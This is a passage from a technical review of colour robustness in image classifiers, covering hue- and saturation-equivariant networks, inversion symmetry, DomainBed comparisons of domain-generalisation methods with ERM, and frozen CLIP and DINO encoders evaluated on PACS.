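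This works for any filter because a rotation preserves dot products. If H is the rotation, p a pixel and w the filter's weights for it, then

(Hp) · w = p · (H⁻¹w).

Rotating an image's colours has the same effect on a filter's response as rotating the filter's colours in the opposite direction. A hue shift of one step therefore moves each response to the next slot without changing its value. Preprocessing must also preserve this symmetry, so Lengyel and colleagues normalise all three channels with one shared mean and standard deviation instead of separate values for each channel.

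Pooling makes the whole network invariant to hue shifts of 120°, so a pooled classifier gives the same output for the red tulip on grey and the blue one. It can still use the difference in hue between a petal and a leaf, because the layers before pooling keep both hues, and it can respond to hue differences smaller than 120°. Without pooling, the network also keeps the information that separates hues 120° apart. Yang and colleagues used such unpooled features to sort the CIFAR-10 cars by hue.

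Lengyel and colleagues used coloured MNIST digits to test when the extra information helps. In one task, the network had to name both the digit and its colour (red, green or blue), and some of the 30 combinations were rare in training. The unpooled equivariant network reached 91.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 71.6 for an ordinary CNN with about as many weights. The gain was largest for the rare combinations, because a network that shares filters across hues can learn the shape of a green 7 from red ones. The pooled network scored 29.4 per cent and the greyscale network 24.2. A network that cannot distinguish the three colours can be right at most a third of the time. In *Beyond RGB*, Abbring, van den Bos and colleagues independently repeated the comparison between the first two networks and obtained 85.2 and 66.8 per cent.

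In a second task, each digit had a typical hue and the network had to identify only the digit. The equivariant network beat the ordinary one however much the hues varied. But once the standard deviation of the hue reached 48°, the pooled network did better than the unpooled one, because colour no longer helped to identify the digit.

### Flowers and other photographs

For photographs, Lengyel and colleagues replaced the convolutions in ResNets with pooled equivariant ones and narrowed the networks to keep the number of weights about the same. Flowers-102 contains 102 kinds of flower. The last four columns below give the average accuracy over test-time hue shifts from −180° to 180°.

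| Dataset | Ordinary images, standard | Ordinary images, equivariant | Shifted, standard | Shifted, equivariant | Shifted, standard with jitter | Shifted, equivariant with jitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers-102 | 66.8% | 68.2% | 13.4% | 33.3% | 68.4% | 73.9% |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 69.9% | 70.2% | 37.6% | 54.0% | 72.3% | 72.9% |
| Stanford Cars | 76.5% | 76.2% | 55.6% | 67.2% | 80.7% | 79.8% |
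| Caltech-101 | 71.6% | 70.2% | 51.1% | 62.2% | 73.6% | 73.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 93.7% | 93.7% | 85.3% | 90.9% | 92.9% | 93.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.3% | 71.4% | 47.0% | 59.0% | 69.1% | 71.1% |
| STL-10 | 83.8% | 84.2% | 67.6% | 78.3% | 83.7% | 84.0% |
| ImageNet | 69.7% | 66.9% | 54.7% | 56.9% | 67.1% | 64.5% |

Equivariance improved accuracy under hue shifts on all eight datasets, but an ordinary network trained with colour jitter did better on every one, because the equivariant network's three rotations cover only three angles. On the flower dataset, its accuracy peaked at −120°, 0° and 120° and fell in between. Jitter trains the network on the angles between the peaks, and the equivariant network needed only a small amount of jitter.

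When both networks were trained with jitter, equivariance added 5.4 points on shifted flowers and 1.9 on CIFAR-100. It added less than a point on three datasets and nothing on Caltech-101, and it lowered accuracy on Stanford Cars and ImageNet. Abbring and colleagues similarly concluded that equivariance helps significantly only when it is combined with jitter and colour matters a great deal in the dataset.

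Even on flowers, preserving colour may not explain the gain. Lengyel and colleagues also tested CIConv-W, a network whose first layer computes colour-invariant features. With jitter, it scored 75.1 per cent on ordinary flowers and 75.7 on shifted ones, slightly above the equivariant network's 74.2 and 73.9. However, CIConv-W is not a general replacement for the equivariant network, because it reached only 75.3 per cent on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures without jitter.

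Fully equivariant networks lost accuracy on ImageNet partly because keeping the number of weights fixed made them narrower. Lengyel and colleagues also expected later layers to need filters for particular colours, so they tried networks with equivariant layers in only the first two of four stages, followed by pooling and ordinary layers. Without jitter, this version scored 70.0 per cent on ordinary ImageNet pictures and 62.3 per cent on shifted ones, better than the standard network on both.

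### Transforming the picture instead of the filters

Rotations other than multiples of 120° can produce impossible colours. At 60°, the formulas send pure red (1, 0, 0) to (0.67, 0.67, −0.33), and no picture can contain a negative amount of blue. The nearest valid colour is (0.67, 0.67, 0), and rotating that back by 60° gives (0.89, 0.22, 0.22), a duller red than the original. The two kinds of hue shift also differ at this angle, since an HSV hue shift of 60° turns pure red into full yellow, (1, 1, 0).

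The filters assume an exact hue rotation, but rotating a picture's hues can produce invalid colours, and clipping these to the valid range makes the rotation inexact. When Lengyel and colleagues used more than three rotations, the accuracy peaks had different heights. The peaks became equal when the team rotated the test pictures without clipping.

Yang and colleagues avoid the problem by changing the input image. They represent its colours by hue, saturation and luminance (HSL), where luminance is the average of a pixel's largest and smallest channel values, and saturation is defined slightly differently than in HSV. The first layer makes several copies of the image, with hues shifted in equal steps around the 360° hue circle. Because hue is circular, every copy has valid colours. The network applies the same filters to all the copies, and later layers share weights across them as before.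 Shifting the input's hue by one step produces the same copies in a different order.

To measure the improvement, they compare the features of a shifted picture with the correspondingly reordered features of the original:

equivariance error = |Φ(T_g x) − T′_g Φ(x)| / |Φ(T_g x) + T′_g Φ(x)|.

Their error was more than a thousand times smaller than the 2023 design's. But they compared networks with four hues 90° apart, where clipping affects the 2023 design, rather than three hues, where its rotations are exact.

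The effect on accuracy was much smaller. One test used computer-generated pictures of coloured shapes, with half the hues used for training and the other half for testing. With four hues, the older design misclassified 0.6 per cent of the test pictures and the new one misclassified none. With three hues, both misclassified 0.03 per cent or less. An ordinary CNN misclassified 51 per cent, so almost all the benefit came from having a hue symmetry at all.

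On photographs with no added colour change, the new network with four hues scored 79.6 per cent on Stanford Cars, compared with 74.6 for a standard ResNet, and 72.6 on Oxford-IIIT Pet, compared with 68.5. It scored lower than the ResNet by 1.0 point on CIFAR-10, 2.7 on CIFAR-100 and 2.1 on STL-10. On ImageNet, a version with three hues scored only 0.4 points higher than the standard network in a single training run.

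### Saturation, luminance and tissue images

Saturation and luminance are bounded, so they cannot wrap round as hue does. The 2024 network shifts them by adding a fixed amount and clipping the result at the maximum, which makes the symmetry only approximate. Abbring and colleagues built similar networks in HSV colour space and found no equivariance to saturation or value shifts. They suspected that clipping prevented equivariance to saturation shifts.

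Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Hypertoroidal Covering for Perfect Color Equivariance*, remove the ends by placing the values on a circle. For saturation s on a scale from 0 to 1, this amounts to

s = ½ + ½ sin φ.

The network makes its copies at equal steps around the circle of angles φ. The average equivariance error for saturation fell from 0.445 in the 2024 network to about 0.000005.

This near-perfect symmetry applies to steps round the circle, which differ from ordinary saturation shifts. A step of 30° raises a saturation of 0.5 to 0.75 but lowers a saturation of 1 to 0.93. The advantage of exact symmetry is correspondingly less clear on pictures whose luminance the researchers simply reduced by 0.5. Both luminance networks classified these much better than a standard ResNet, but the 2026 network, with its exact symmetry, did only about as well as the 2024 one. On CIFAR-10, the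 ResNet classified 63.2 per cent correctly, the 2024 network 74.4 and the 2026 network 74.7. On Caltech-101, the figures were 26.1, 50.5 and 49.6 per cent.

Camelyon17, a dataset of stained lymph-node tissue images from five hospitals, tests the method on naturally occurring colour differences. The networks classify tissue from a hospital whose images were not in the training data. Both papers by Yang and colleagues used ResNet-50 as the baseline, and the results are averages over five runs.

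| Network | Accuracy on tissue from the new hospital |
|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 71.1% |
| Colour-equivariant convolutions (2023), three hues | 71.2% |
| 2024 network, four hues | 72.5% |
| 2024 network, three saturations | 83.9% |
| 2024 network, four hues and three saturations | 80.9% |
| 2026 network, four saturations | 87.9% |
| 2026 network, four luminances | 78.1% |
| 2026 network, four of each | 80.0% |

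Hue symmetry hardly helped, while saturation symmetry raised accuracy by 13 to 17 points, which makes sense because image saturation varies between hospitals. The symmetry has to match the difference between the domains. Adding other symmetries can lower accuracy because the network must become narrower to accommodate them.

The size of the gain is less certain. The standard network's accuracy varied by about 7.6 points between runs, and the two papers describe different splits of the hospitals into training and test sets but report the same baseline figure. Neither paper compares the tissue results with greyscale input or augmented training, which would need far fewer resources. On Caltech-101 pictures with reduced saturation, AugMix reached 64.5 per cent, compared with 57.8 per cent for the 2026 saturation network.

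### The computing cost

An equivariant network needs more computation than a standard network with the same number of weights, because it applies each weight several times. Lengyel and colleagues' ResNet-18 needed 3.6 billion multiplications and additions per picture in its standard form, and 10.3 billion with equivariant layers throughout. Abbring and colleagues found that an equivariant flower classifier took 2.3 times as long to test. But in their experiments, jitter made training take about six times as long.

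A network that combines colour symmetries has to process every combination of them, so four hues, four saturations and four luminances require 64 versions of each picture. Yang and colleagues report that this increased training memory for a ResNet-18 from 1.0 to 32.1 gibibytes and made training about 12 times slower.

Correcting the picture before classifying it takes less design work than building symmetry into the network, though not necessarily less computation. *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (2025) presents FOCAL, which tries different versions of a test picture and uses large pretrained models to choose the most typical-looking one. It needs no retraining or special architecture. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, it improved the accuracy of CLIP, a large model trained on pictures and text, by 9.9 per cent under colour shifts and 4.1 per cent under contrast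 shifts. Specialised methods trained to correct colours still did better. *Adaptive Canonicalization with Application to Invariant Anisotropic Geometric Networks* (2025) points out that a small change in the picture may abruptly change which version FOCAL selects.

### Inversion as a two-element symmetry

Colour inversion is better suited to built-in symmetry than hue shifts are. Under inversion, an image has only two versions, the original and the negative, and both have valid pixel values, so no clipping is needed.

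Building in symmetry under colour inversion starts with subtracting ½ from every channel value, so that inverting the resulting picture u gives −u. The first layer applies each learned filter w and its opposite, −w, giving responses r and −r. Inverting the picture swaps these responses, and they stay swapped after the network adds the same constant to both and applies the ReLU.

Each feature now has two slots, p and q. A later layer with weights A and B computes

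Ap + Bq and Aq + Bp.

Swapping p and q swaps these two results, so the symmetry passes through every layer. Taking the larger value at the end gives

f(1 − x) = f(x)

for any weights. Accuracy on negatives then equals accuracy on the originals exactly, even if the network trained only on ordinary photographs. The border that convolutions add round a picture must be mid-grey, because a black border would not change when the picture is inverted.

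Two earlier results support parts of this construction. *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks with A Mathematical Model* (2016) shows that reversing the sign of every first-layer filter in a version of LeNet-5 makes the network treat negatives exactly as it previously treated originals. *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries* (2023), which studied mirrored pictures, proves that if a ReLU network is equivariant at every layer, the symmetry must act on its features by permuting channels. Swapping two slots is the simplest such permutation.

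The hue-equivariant networks are not equivariant to colour inversion. In HSL, inversion rotates hue by 180°, leaves saturation unchanged, and changes luminance from L to 1 − L. Hue equivariance handles the rotation, but neither it nor equivariance to luminance shifts handles the reversal of light and dark.

The 2026 method comes closer, since Yang and colleagues briefly describe a version that places the red, green and blue values on circles. By the formula given above for saturation, a half-turn changes ½ + ½ sin φ to ½ − ½ sin φ, so it replaces a value v by 1 − v. Half-turns in all three channels would therefore produce the exact negative. For this network, they show only feature maps for shifted channels and do not report accuracy on negatives.

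The closest tested design is Le and Kayal's sign-blind first layer, which handled negatives well but lowered accuracy on regular images. The layer is invariant rather than equivariant because it discards the sign of each edge immediately. A network that kept both signs until the final pooling might lose less accuracy, because it could still compare the signs of different edges in the same image. None of the colour-equivariant networks described here has a published result on negatives that would test this.

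## Whether domain-generalisation methods beat standard training, and on what

Unlike augmentation and built-in symmetry, methods that compare several training domains don't require anyone to specify the colour change beforehand. They would therefore be valuable against unforeseen changes, provided they are more accurate than ERM. By 2020 researchers had published results for more than thirty such methods, but the studies used different datasets, networks and ways of choosing the final model, which made the results very hard to compare.

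### DomainBed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a set of programs that trains and tests every method under the same conditions. Its first version compared ERM with eight specialised methods on seven datasets. Two are altered versions of MNIST, called Coloured MNIST and Rotated MNIST. Each domain in Rotated MNIST turns the digits by a different angle. PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet vary the style, from photographs to clip art and sketches. VLCS combines four collections of ordinary photographs, and Terra Incognita contains photographs of wild animals taken by automatic cameras in different places. None of the seven has a domain of negatives or hue-shifted pictures.

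The specialised methods included IRM, group DRO, CORAL, DANN and C-DANN, a version of DANN that accounts for class when aligning features. MMD aligns whole feature distributions. Mixup trains on blends of two pictures from different domains, with their labels blended in the same proportion. MLDG is designed to find updates on some training domains that also reduce the loss on others.

Every method has hyperparameters, which are settings fixed before training, such as the size of the training steps or the weight λ of a penalty. For each method and each test domain, DomainBed draws 20 random combinations of hyperparameters and trains a network with each. It uses 80 per cent of each domain for training or final testing and the other 20 per cent for choosing among the 20 networks. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran the entire procedure three times with new random choices, training 45,900 networks in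 total, so that their error margins would include variation from the random search.

ERM beat the best published results they had found. It averaged 85.7 per cent on PACS, up from 84.5, and 67.5 per cent on Office-Home, up from 65.5. They suspected that this was due to a larger network (ResNet-50), strong augmentation and careful tuning, and on Rotated MNIST also to more training data. The specialised methods could use all of these too, and the table gives their results when they did. The first three columns of results are averages over all seven datasets, each under a different rule for choosing a model.

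| Method | Average, training-domain validation | Average, leave-one-domain-out | Average, test-domain validation | Coloured MNIST, training-domain validation | Coloured MNIST, test-domain validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% | 52.0% | 58.5% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 62.9% | 69.2% | 51.8% | 70.2% |
| Group DRO | 65.5% | 61.8% | 68.4% | 52.0% | 61.2% |
| Mixup | 67.1% | 63.6% | 69.0% | 51.9% | 58.4% |
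| MLDG | 66.8% | 64.2% | 69.1% | 51.6% | 58.4% |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 63.9% | 69.1% | 51.7% | 57.6% |
| MMD | 66.8% | 64.7% | 69.4% | 51.8% | 63.4% |
| DANN | 66.4% | 61.2% | 68.2% | 51.5% | 58.3% |
| C-DANN | 66.1% | 61.1% | 68.7% | 51.9% | 62.0% |

No method beat ERM's average by more than one point under any rule. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that a substantial improvement on these datasets had proved hard to get, not that better methods are impossible. Some differences on individual datasets were larger. For example, IRM and group DRO scored 5.5 and 7.5 points below ERM on DomainNet, and IRM's gap there explains most of its deficit in the first column.

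### Choosing a model without the test domain

In ordinary machine learning, researchers choose the network with the highest accuracy on held-out images from the same source as the test images. They can't do this in domain generalisation because they have no images from the test domain when choosing, so any selection rule has to assume something about how that domain relates to the training domains.

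Training-domain validation uses held-back images from the training domains, which makes sense if the test images are similar to the training images. Leave-one-domain-out validation holds out each training domain in turn, trains on the others, and measures accuracy on the one held out. It assumes that training and test domains come from a common population of domains. Test-domain validation uses labelled images from the test domain itself. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz report it for comparison but do not accept it as a valid benchmark, and they limit each method to 20 evaluations on those images.

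Results on Coloured MNIST depend heavily on how a network is selected. Suppose the test domain has the reversed colours, and a search produces one network that uses only colour and another that uses only shape. The colour network is more accurate on validation images from the training domains, so it is selected under training-domain validation and then fails on the test domain. One of the 20 networks trained with IRM may be good, but it would be discarded under this selection rule.

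This also explains why every method scores about 52 per cent in the fourth column. DomainBed tests on each of the three colour domains in turn. In two of these tests, the reversed domain is in the training data, so colour is of little use overall and the network learns shape, which gives at most 75 per cent. When the reversed domain is the test domain, the network relies on colour and scores 10 per cent. The average of 75, 75 and 10 is 53. Under test-domain validation, IRM rises to 70.2 per cent and overtakes ERM in the overall average, but its average on the other six datasets is 1.8 points lower than ERM's.

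In *Empirical Study on Optimizer Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Naganuma, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) likewise note that validation and test accuracy are negatively related on Coloured MNIST. They used over 20,000 models to compare optimisers, the procedures that adjust a network's weights. Adaptive optimisers such as Adam scale the step separately for each weight, while non-adaptive ones use a common step size. The two groups did about equally well on the training distribution, but the adaptive optimisers had lower best accuracy under distribution shift on 10 of 12 tasks. A new method tested with a better optimiser than its rivals could therefore seem more robust than it is.

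Validation on ordinary photographs is a poor guide to accuracy on negatives. It can even favour the wrong network, since the CIFAR-10 network that learned both polarities was slightly less accurate on ordinary images. Someone who expects negatives can solve this by inverting the validation pictures, without new photographs. But they could also invert the training pictures, which is much more effective than choosing well among networks trained without negatives.

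### Later methods and what happened on re-testing

Researchers have kept publishing methods that beat ERM. *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) reproduces a later set of official DomainBed results for the six datasets other than DomainNet, in which CORAL averages 71.8 per cent and ERM 70.9. The paper's own method, DAT, was more accurate than ERM on most of the datasets. CORAL's lead is less than a percentage point, but it is consistent enough to be taken seriously.

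Re-testing has reduced some much larger leads. The method IB-ERM has a published accuracy of 56.4 per cent on Terra Incognita, against 46.1 for ERM in DomainBed. When *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) re-ran both methods, IB-ERM scored 50.3 and ERM 49.0, which cut the lead from 10.3 points to 1.3. On Office-Home, the re-run IB-ERM was 1.5 points worse than ERM. The cause of the discrepancy is unclear, but it may be the rule used to select models, since switching to test-domain validation was enough to raise ERM's score on Terra Incognita by 5.5 points in the original DomainBed experiments.

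Some recent papers still use images from the test domain to choose models. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) does this and reports that its method ranks first or second on the real image collections but brings no significant improvement on the synthetic ones. If every method uses the same selection rule, the comparison is fair in that sense, but users without test-domain images still can't tell from it which method to pick.

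Improvements to ERM itself have been at least as large. *ERM++* (2023) tunes the training length, validation split, choice of pretrained weights and regularisation. With a ResNet-50, this improved on earlier ERM baselines by more than 5 per cent on five datasets, and the paper claims better results than all the leading specialised methods on the DomainBed datasets. *Reappraising Domain Generalization in Neural Networks* (2021) beat the next best method on PACS by more than 5 points, but it used a larger and stronger network, Inception-ResNet, which makes the comparison uneven. A fairer test in the same paper added the specialised methods to this well-trained ERM, and none improved it.

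*SimpleDG* (2022), which added augmentation and an ensemble of networks to ERM, came second in both tracks of the NICO Challenge 2022. The contest used NICO++, whose domains include different object colours, backgrounds and seasons, according to *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023). Outside image classification, *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) found no training objective significantly better than ERM overall.

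*Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) proves that when the relation between inputs and labels differs across domains, a model can do strictly better by using information about which domain an example comes from than by pooling the domains. This would apply if yellow indicated one species of iris in ordinary pictures and another in hue-shifted ones. But inverting the colours in a picture of a horse doesn't change its label, so the result gives no reason to abandon ERM for broad classes of object.

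### Mild and strong shifts of the same kind

DomainBed tests each kind of change at a roughly fixed strength. Li, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, varied the strength. Their NoisyMNIST adds random noise to every pixel at ten levels, with standard deviations from 0.08 to 0.8. They trained networks on clean digits and digits with the weakest noise, using ERM and more than 20 other methods, and tested them at every level.

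The table shows each method's average accuracy at a noise level of 0.32 and the next two levels, for the three networks out of 20 that did best at 0.32.

| Method | Small CNN, noise 0.32 | Noise 0.40 | Noise 0.48 | ResNet-50, noise 0.32 | Noise 0.40 | Noise 0.48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 77.8% | 47.7% | 26.5% | 97.4% | 84.0% | 54.8% |
| IRM | 78.7% | 57.6% | 38.0% | 95.7% | 82.4% | 56.6% |
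| REx | 90.1% | 74.3% | 53.4% | 64.6% | 32.1% | 17.4% |
| Group DRO | 74.0% | 50.3% | 29.9% | 82.4% | 53.1% | 30.5% |
| Mixup | 93.2% | 84.1% | 69.2% | 85.4% | 49.2% | 26.6% |

All of them deteriorated quickly. The small ERM network lost 30 points when the noise rose by a quarter, so a good score at one noise level was a poor guide to the score at the next. The ranking of methods also depended on the network. REx and Mixup were far better than ERM with the small network and far worse with ResNet-50, so testing only one of these networks could have led to either conclusion.

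Li and colleagues also looked at which parts of the digits the networks relied on. ERM used small local features, which predict the class very well in clean images but are easily corrupted by noise. CAD, the method that did best under the strongest noise, relied more on the overall structure of a digit. Both were highly accurate on clean digits, so ordinary test accuracy did not reveal the difference.

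These numbers don't transfer directly to colour, because noise destroys information that a hue shift preserves. The study's second dataset, LowLightCIFAR10, is closer to the value shift because it darkens photographs, though it also adds the grain of pictures taken in poor light. There too, the networks that did best at mild levels were often worse than others at strong levels. *CNS-Bench* (2025) similarly found that the ranking of classifiers depended on how much the contrast was changed.

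Training on the strongest change does not always protect against milder ones. Networks trained on heavy noise also handled light noise, but on LowLightCIFAR10, adding the darkest pictures to the clean ones significantly reduced accuracy at mild levels and also lowered it on clean pictures. Adding pictures from the middle of the range did protect against milder darkening. For a value shift or a hue shift, it therefore seems safer to train on the whole range than on the original and one extreme. In the other direction, Modas (2022) warns in *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* that training on rotations of up to 10° may not protect against larger ones.

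### When invariance methods help

IRM and REx beat ERM on some problems. *Understanding Domain Generalization* (Qiao and Low, 2024) traces part of this advantage to wrong labels in the training set (label noise). The paper's theory concerns linear classifiers with far more weights than training examples. Such classifiers can fit every example by memorising the ones their features misclassify.

Suppose there are n examples with two classes. A stable feature gives the true label every time, and a shortcut gives it for a share γ of the examples. Now flip a random share η of the labels. A classifier that uses the stable feature has to memorise the flipped examples, ηn in all. A classifier that uses the shortcut has to memorise every example where the shortcut disagrees with the recorded label,

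n · [(1 − γ)(1 − η) + γη].

The second number is larger by

n(1 − γ)(1 − 2η).

With 1,000 training examples and a shortcut that is right 85 per cent of the time, the shortcut classifier has to memorise 150 more examples than the stable one if all labels are correct, but only 75 more if a quarter of the labels are flipped. Memorising requires larger weights, and gradient descent, the usual way of adjusting the weights step by step, tends towards the solution with the smallest ones. If the shortcut itself needs smaller weights to learn, enough label noise can therefore make gradient descent favour it. More training examples counteract this effect.

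IRM's penalty discourages this memorisation. As the network grows more confident about an example, a strong penalty can outweigh the ordinary loss and lower that confidence again. REx has a similar effect, while nothing in the ERM or Mixup objectives discourages memorising.

Experiments on Coloured MNIST agree with the theory. ERM was competitive with little or no label noise, but IRM and REx did much better than ERM as the noise increased. When Qiao and Low trained for 20,000 steps with a quarter of the labels wrong, ERM, Mixup and group DRO memorised the wrong labels, while IRM and REx largely did not.

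The advantage disappeared on photographs. In Waterbirds, for example, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and most waterbirds appear in front of water. Qiao and Low measured accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. With 10 per cent label noise, ERM scored 61.4 per cent, IRM 58.8 and REx 59.2. REx did better than ERM on some other versions of such data, but the ranking varied between datasets. On PACS and three similar collections, Mixup did best and ERM was a close second.

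Qiao and Low suggest that pretrained networks need too few training steps to memorise much, and that real shortcuts may be no easier to learn than the stable features. The training domains may also differ too little. The reliability of colour differs by 10 percentage points between the two training domains in Coloured MNIST, but the shortcut's reliability differs by less than 2 points in two of the photographic datasets. All three explanations are plausible, but the experiments do not distinguish between them.

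### A recent check with video, sound and vibration

Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, repeated the DomainBed comparison for models that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. They trained 7,402 networks to compare ERM with eight specialised methods on six datasets. They tried each method with its default hyperparameters and ten random alternatives, and chose among these settings by training-domain validation.

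They describe the gains over ERM as marginal, which fits sentiment analysis, where the best method scored 66.6 per cent and ERM 65.6, but understates other results. In recognising kitchen activities from video and sound, the best method beat ERM by 5.1 points, and in diagnosing motor faults from vibration and sound, by 8.3. Under the same selection rule, the largest gain over ERM on any one dataset in the first DomainBed tables was 2.1 points.

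Different methods produced these gains. MBCD, the best method on the kitchen videos, came last on the motors, slightly behind ERM. A specialised method could add several points on a new problem, but these results do not show which one to use. All the methods also fell far short of what was possible. On a dataset whose domains are humans, animals and cartoon figures, the best reached 71.0 per cent, while a model trained on the test domain reached 92.8.

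These experiments also tested models on corrupted input. Blurring the video lowered scores by 8 to 13 points, and a method that ranked second on clean input fell to seventh on corrupted input. This is direct evidence that success across domains need not carry over to synthetic changes, although the only corruptions tested were blur and wind noise in the sound, neither of which involves colour.

### From changes of style to changes of colour

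Negatives and hue shifts are synthetic shifts, made by a program from existing pictures. A natural shift is a difference between real collections, such as photographs from two cities. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, found that robustness to synthetic shifts often behaves differently from robustness to natural ones. Training on more data was the main thing that improved robustness across natural shifts. They also stress controlling for ordinary accuracy. A better classifier usually gets more pictures right in every collection, so a higher score on altered pictures does not by itself show that it is less sensitive to the alteration.

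Other evidence suggests a closer link between robustness to synthetic changes and robustness to natural ones. Taori and colleagues discuss a counter-example, DeepAugment, whose synthetic changes to the training images improved accuracy on ImageNet-R, a collection of objects in different artistic styles. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) reports that, among models that label every pixel of a street scene, those that coped well with synthetic corruptions on average also tended to cope well with real fog, snow and darkness. But the related *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) reports only a weak correlation for synthetic brightness changes alone. Average performance over many synthetic changes may therefore predict natural robustness even when performance on brightness changes, the kind closest to a value shift, predicts it poorly.

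There are reasons to expect some connection between style and colour. Colour jitter also improved accuracy on PACS sketches in experiments by Xu and colleagues, and a network can misuse style in the same way as polarity. *Reappraising Domain Generalization in Neural Networks* describes a network trained on paintings, except that all the giraffes were sketches. The network then labelled sketches of other animals and objects "giraffe", much as the networks that had seen negatives of only some classes mistook every other negative for one of those classes.

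A gain on PACS is weak evidence of a gain on colour changes, partly because the gains on PACS are so small. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) breaks down its results by style, and the gains relevant to colour changes look even smaller there.

| Method | Art painting | Cartoon | Photo | Sketch | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 84.7% | 80.8% | 97.2% | 79.3% | 85.5% |
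| IRM | 84.8% | 76.4% | 96.7% | 76.1% | 83.5% |
| Group DRO | 83.5% | 79.1% | 96.7% | 78.3% | 84.4% |
| CORAL | 88.3% | 80.0% | 97.5% | 78.8% | 86.2% |
| DANN | 86.4% | 77.4% | 97.3% | 73.5% | 83.7% |

CORAL's higher average comes almost entirely from paintings. On sketches, where colour helps least, ERM beat all four of these alternatives. Even a large gain on sketches would be little evidence of robustness to inversion, because the sketches are all dark lines on white.

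DomainBed's training recipe also makes the results harder to interpret, because its colour jitter and occasional greyscale conversion gave all the networks, including ERM's, some tolerance to colour changes. A one-point difference between two of them on PACS could come from how they handle texture, line or composition rather than colour. Conversely, a network can handle negatives almost perfectly and still improve very little on a natural shift, as Volpi and Murino found when they tested their networks on photographs of house numbers.

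Direct tests of domain-generalisation algorithms on these colour changes are very scarce, and there appears to be no published comparison of the DomainBed methods on photographic negatives. The nearest are the following:

- The house-number test with an inverted colour spectrum in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* compares standard training with learned transformations, which had seen unlabelled pictures from the test domain.
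- *Representation via Representations* (2020) tests one alignment method both on PACS and on digits in colours absent from training, such as purple. Accuracy on the digits improved as the number of training domains grew, but digits on a plain background are a much easier case than photographs.
- In Wang and colleagues' test on randomly coloured digits, IRM and DANN did better than ERM but still failed on most of the digits.
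- *Simple, Safe, and Overlooked* (2026) compares methods on medical images, some of which differ in staining. A method that matches colour statistics during training had the highest average accuracy over the classes, 58 per cent. Ordinary colour jitter reached 55, and the paper reports that the DomainBed methods it tested also did worse than colour matching. It ran its rivals with default hyperparameters, however, which is the practice that DomainBed was meant to replace.

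Results on tissue images are also a reason for caution about invariance itself. Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2021) examined where the errors of domain-generalisation methods come from in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*. On Coloured MNIST, most methods achieved invariance only on the training domains. On Camelyon17, a dataset of stained tissue images from different hospitals, making features invariant across the training hospitals lowered their quality on images from new hospitals.

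The missing experiment would take little compute. Researchers could take networks already trained with DomainBed, invert the PACS test photographs or shift their hues through the full circle, and check whether the networks that do best on sketches also lose the least accuracy. They would need to compare networks with similar accuracy on the unaltered photographs, to separate robustness from general skill. They would also need results at every angle, because Li and colleagues' experiments don't show that the best network at 30° is still the best at 180°.

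## What large-scale pre-training changes

For photographs, the networks in the DomainBed comparison started from weights trained on ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million labelled pictures. Many image systems now start from an encoder trained on hundreds of millions of web pictures. An encoder is the featuriser φ from the first section, trained once and reused for many tasks. The added variety might have closed the gaps described so far, either because the encoder learned features that survive a change of style or colour, or because its training data already included pictures with such changes.

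### Encoders and vision-language models

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learns from pictures paired with captions. One network turns picture i into a vector uᵢ and another turns caption j into a vector vⱼ, both of length 1. For a batch of N pairs, training minimises

−(1/N) · Σᵢ log [ exp(uᵢ · vᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(uᵢ · vⱼ / τ) ]

plus the same expression with pictures and captions exchanged, where τ is a learned scale. The loss is low when each picture lies closer to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch. Captions such as "a red bus" reward an encoder for keeping colour, so this objective does not favour invariance to hue.

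The DINO family, here DINOv2 and DINOv3, is self-supervised, meaning that it trains without captions or class labels. Training creates several altered versions of a picture and adjusts one network so that its output on one version matches that of a second network, a slowly updated copy of the first, on another version. The original DINO recipe makes these versions by cropping, blurring, jittering colours and solarising, so it rewards some tolerance of colour changes.

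A vision-language model such as Qwen3-VL passes the features from an image encoder to a language model, which answers written questions about the picture.

### Frozen encoders on PACS

The 2025 experiments in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* kept the encoders' weights frozen and trained only a linear classifier on their features, with the usual leave-one-domain-out evaluation on PACS. A second version of the classifier also received a short description of the domain, such as "a pencil sketch", which a language model had turned into a vector m. Its score for class k is

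s_k = w_k · φ(x) + v_k · m + b_k.

The last column gives the share of the plain classifier's errors that the description removed.

| Encoder | Sketches | Photos | Average | Average with description | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP base, 32-pixel patches | 87.0% | 99.6% | 95.0% | 95.4% | 8% |
| CLIP base, 16-pixel patches | 90.9% | 99.7% | 96.7% | 96.8% | 3% |
| CLIP large | 95.4% | 99.9% | 98.6% | 98.6% | 0% |
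| DINOv2 small | 79.8% | 85.8% | 87.6% | 89.0% | 11% |
| DINOv2 base | 87.3% | 95.5% | 93.8% | 94.1% | 6% |
| DINOv2 large | 92.3% | 96.4% | 96.1% | 96.3% | 7% |
| DINOv3 small | 85.1% | 94.3% | 91.7% | 93.3% | 20% |
| DINOv3 base | 93.6% | 79.6% | 91.3% | 94.0% | 31% |
| DINOv3 large | 96.2% | 92.3% | 95.4% | 96.2% | 17% |

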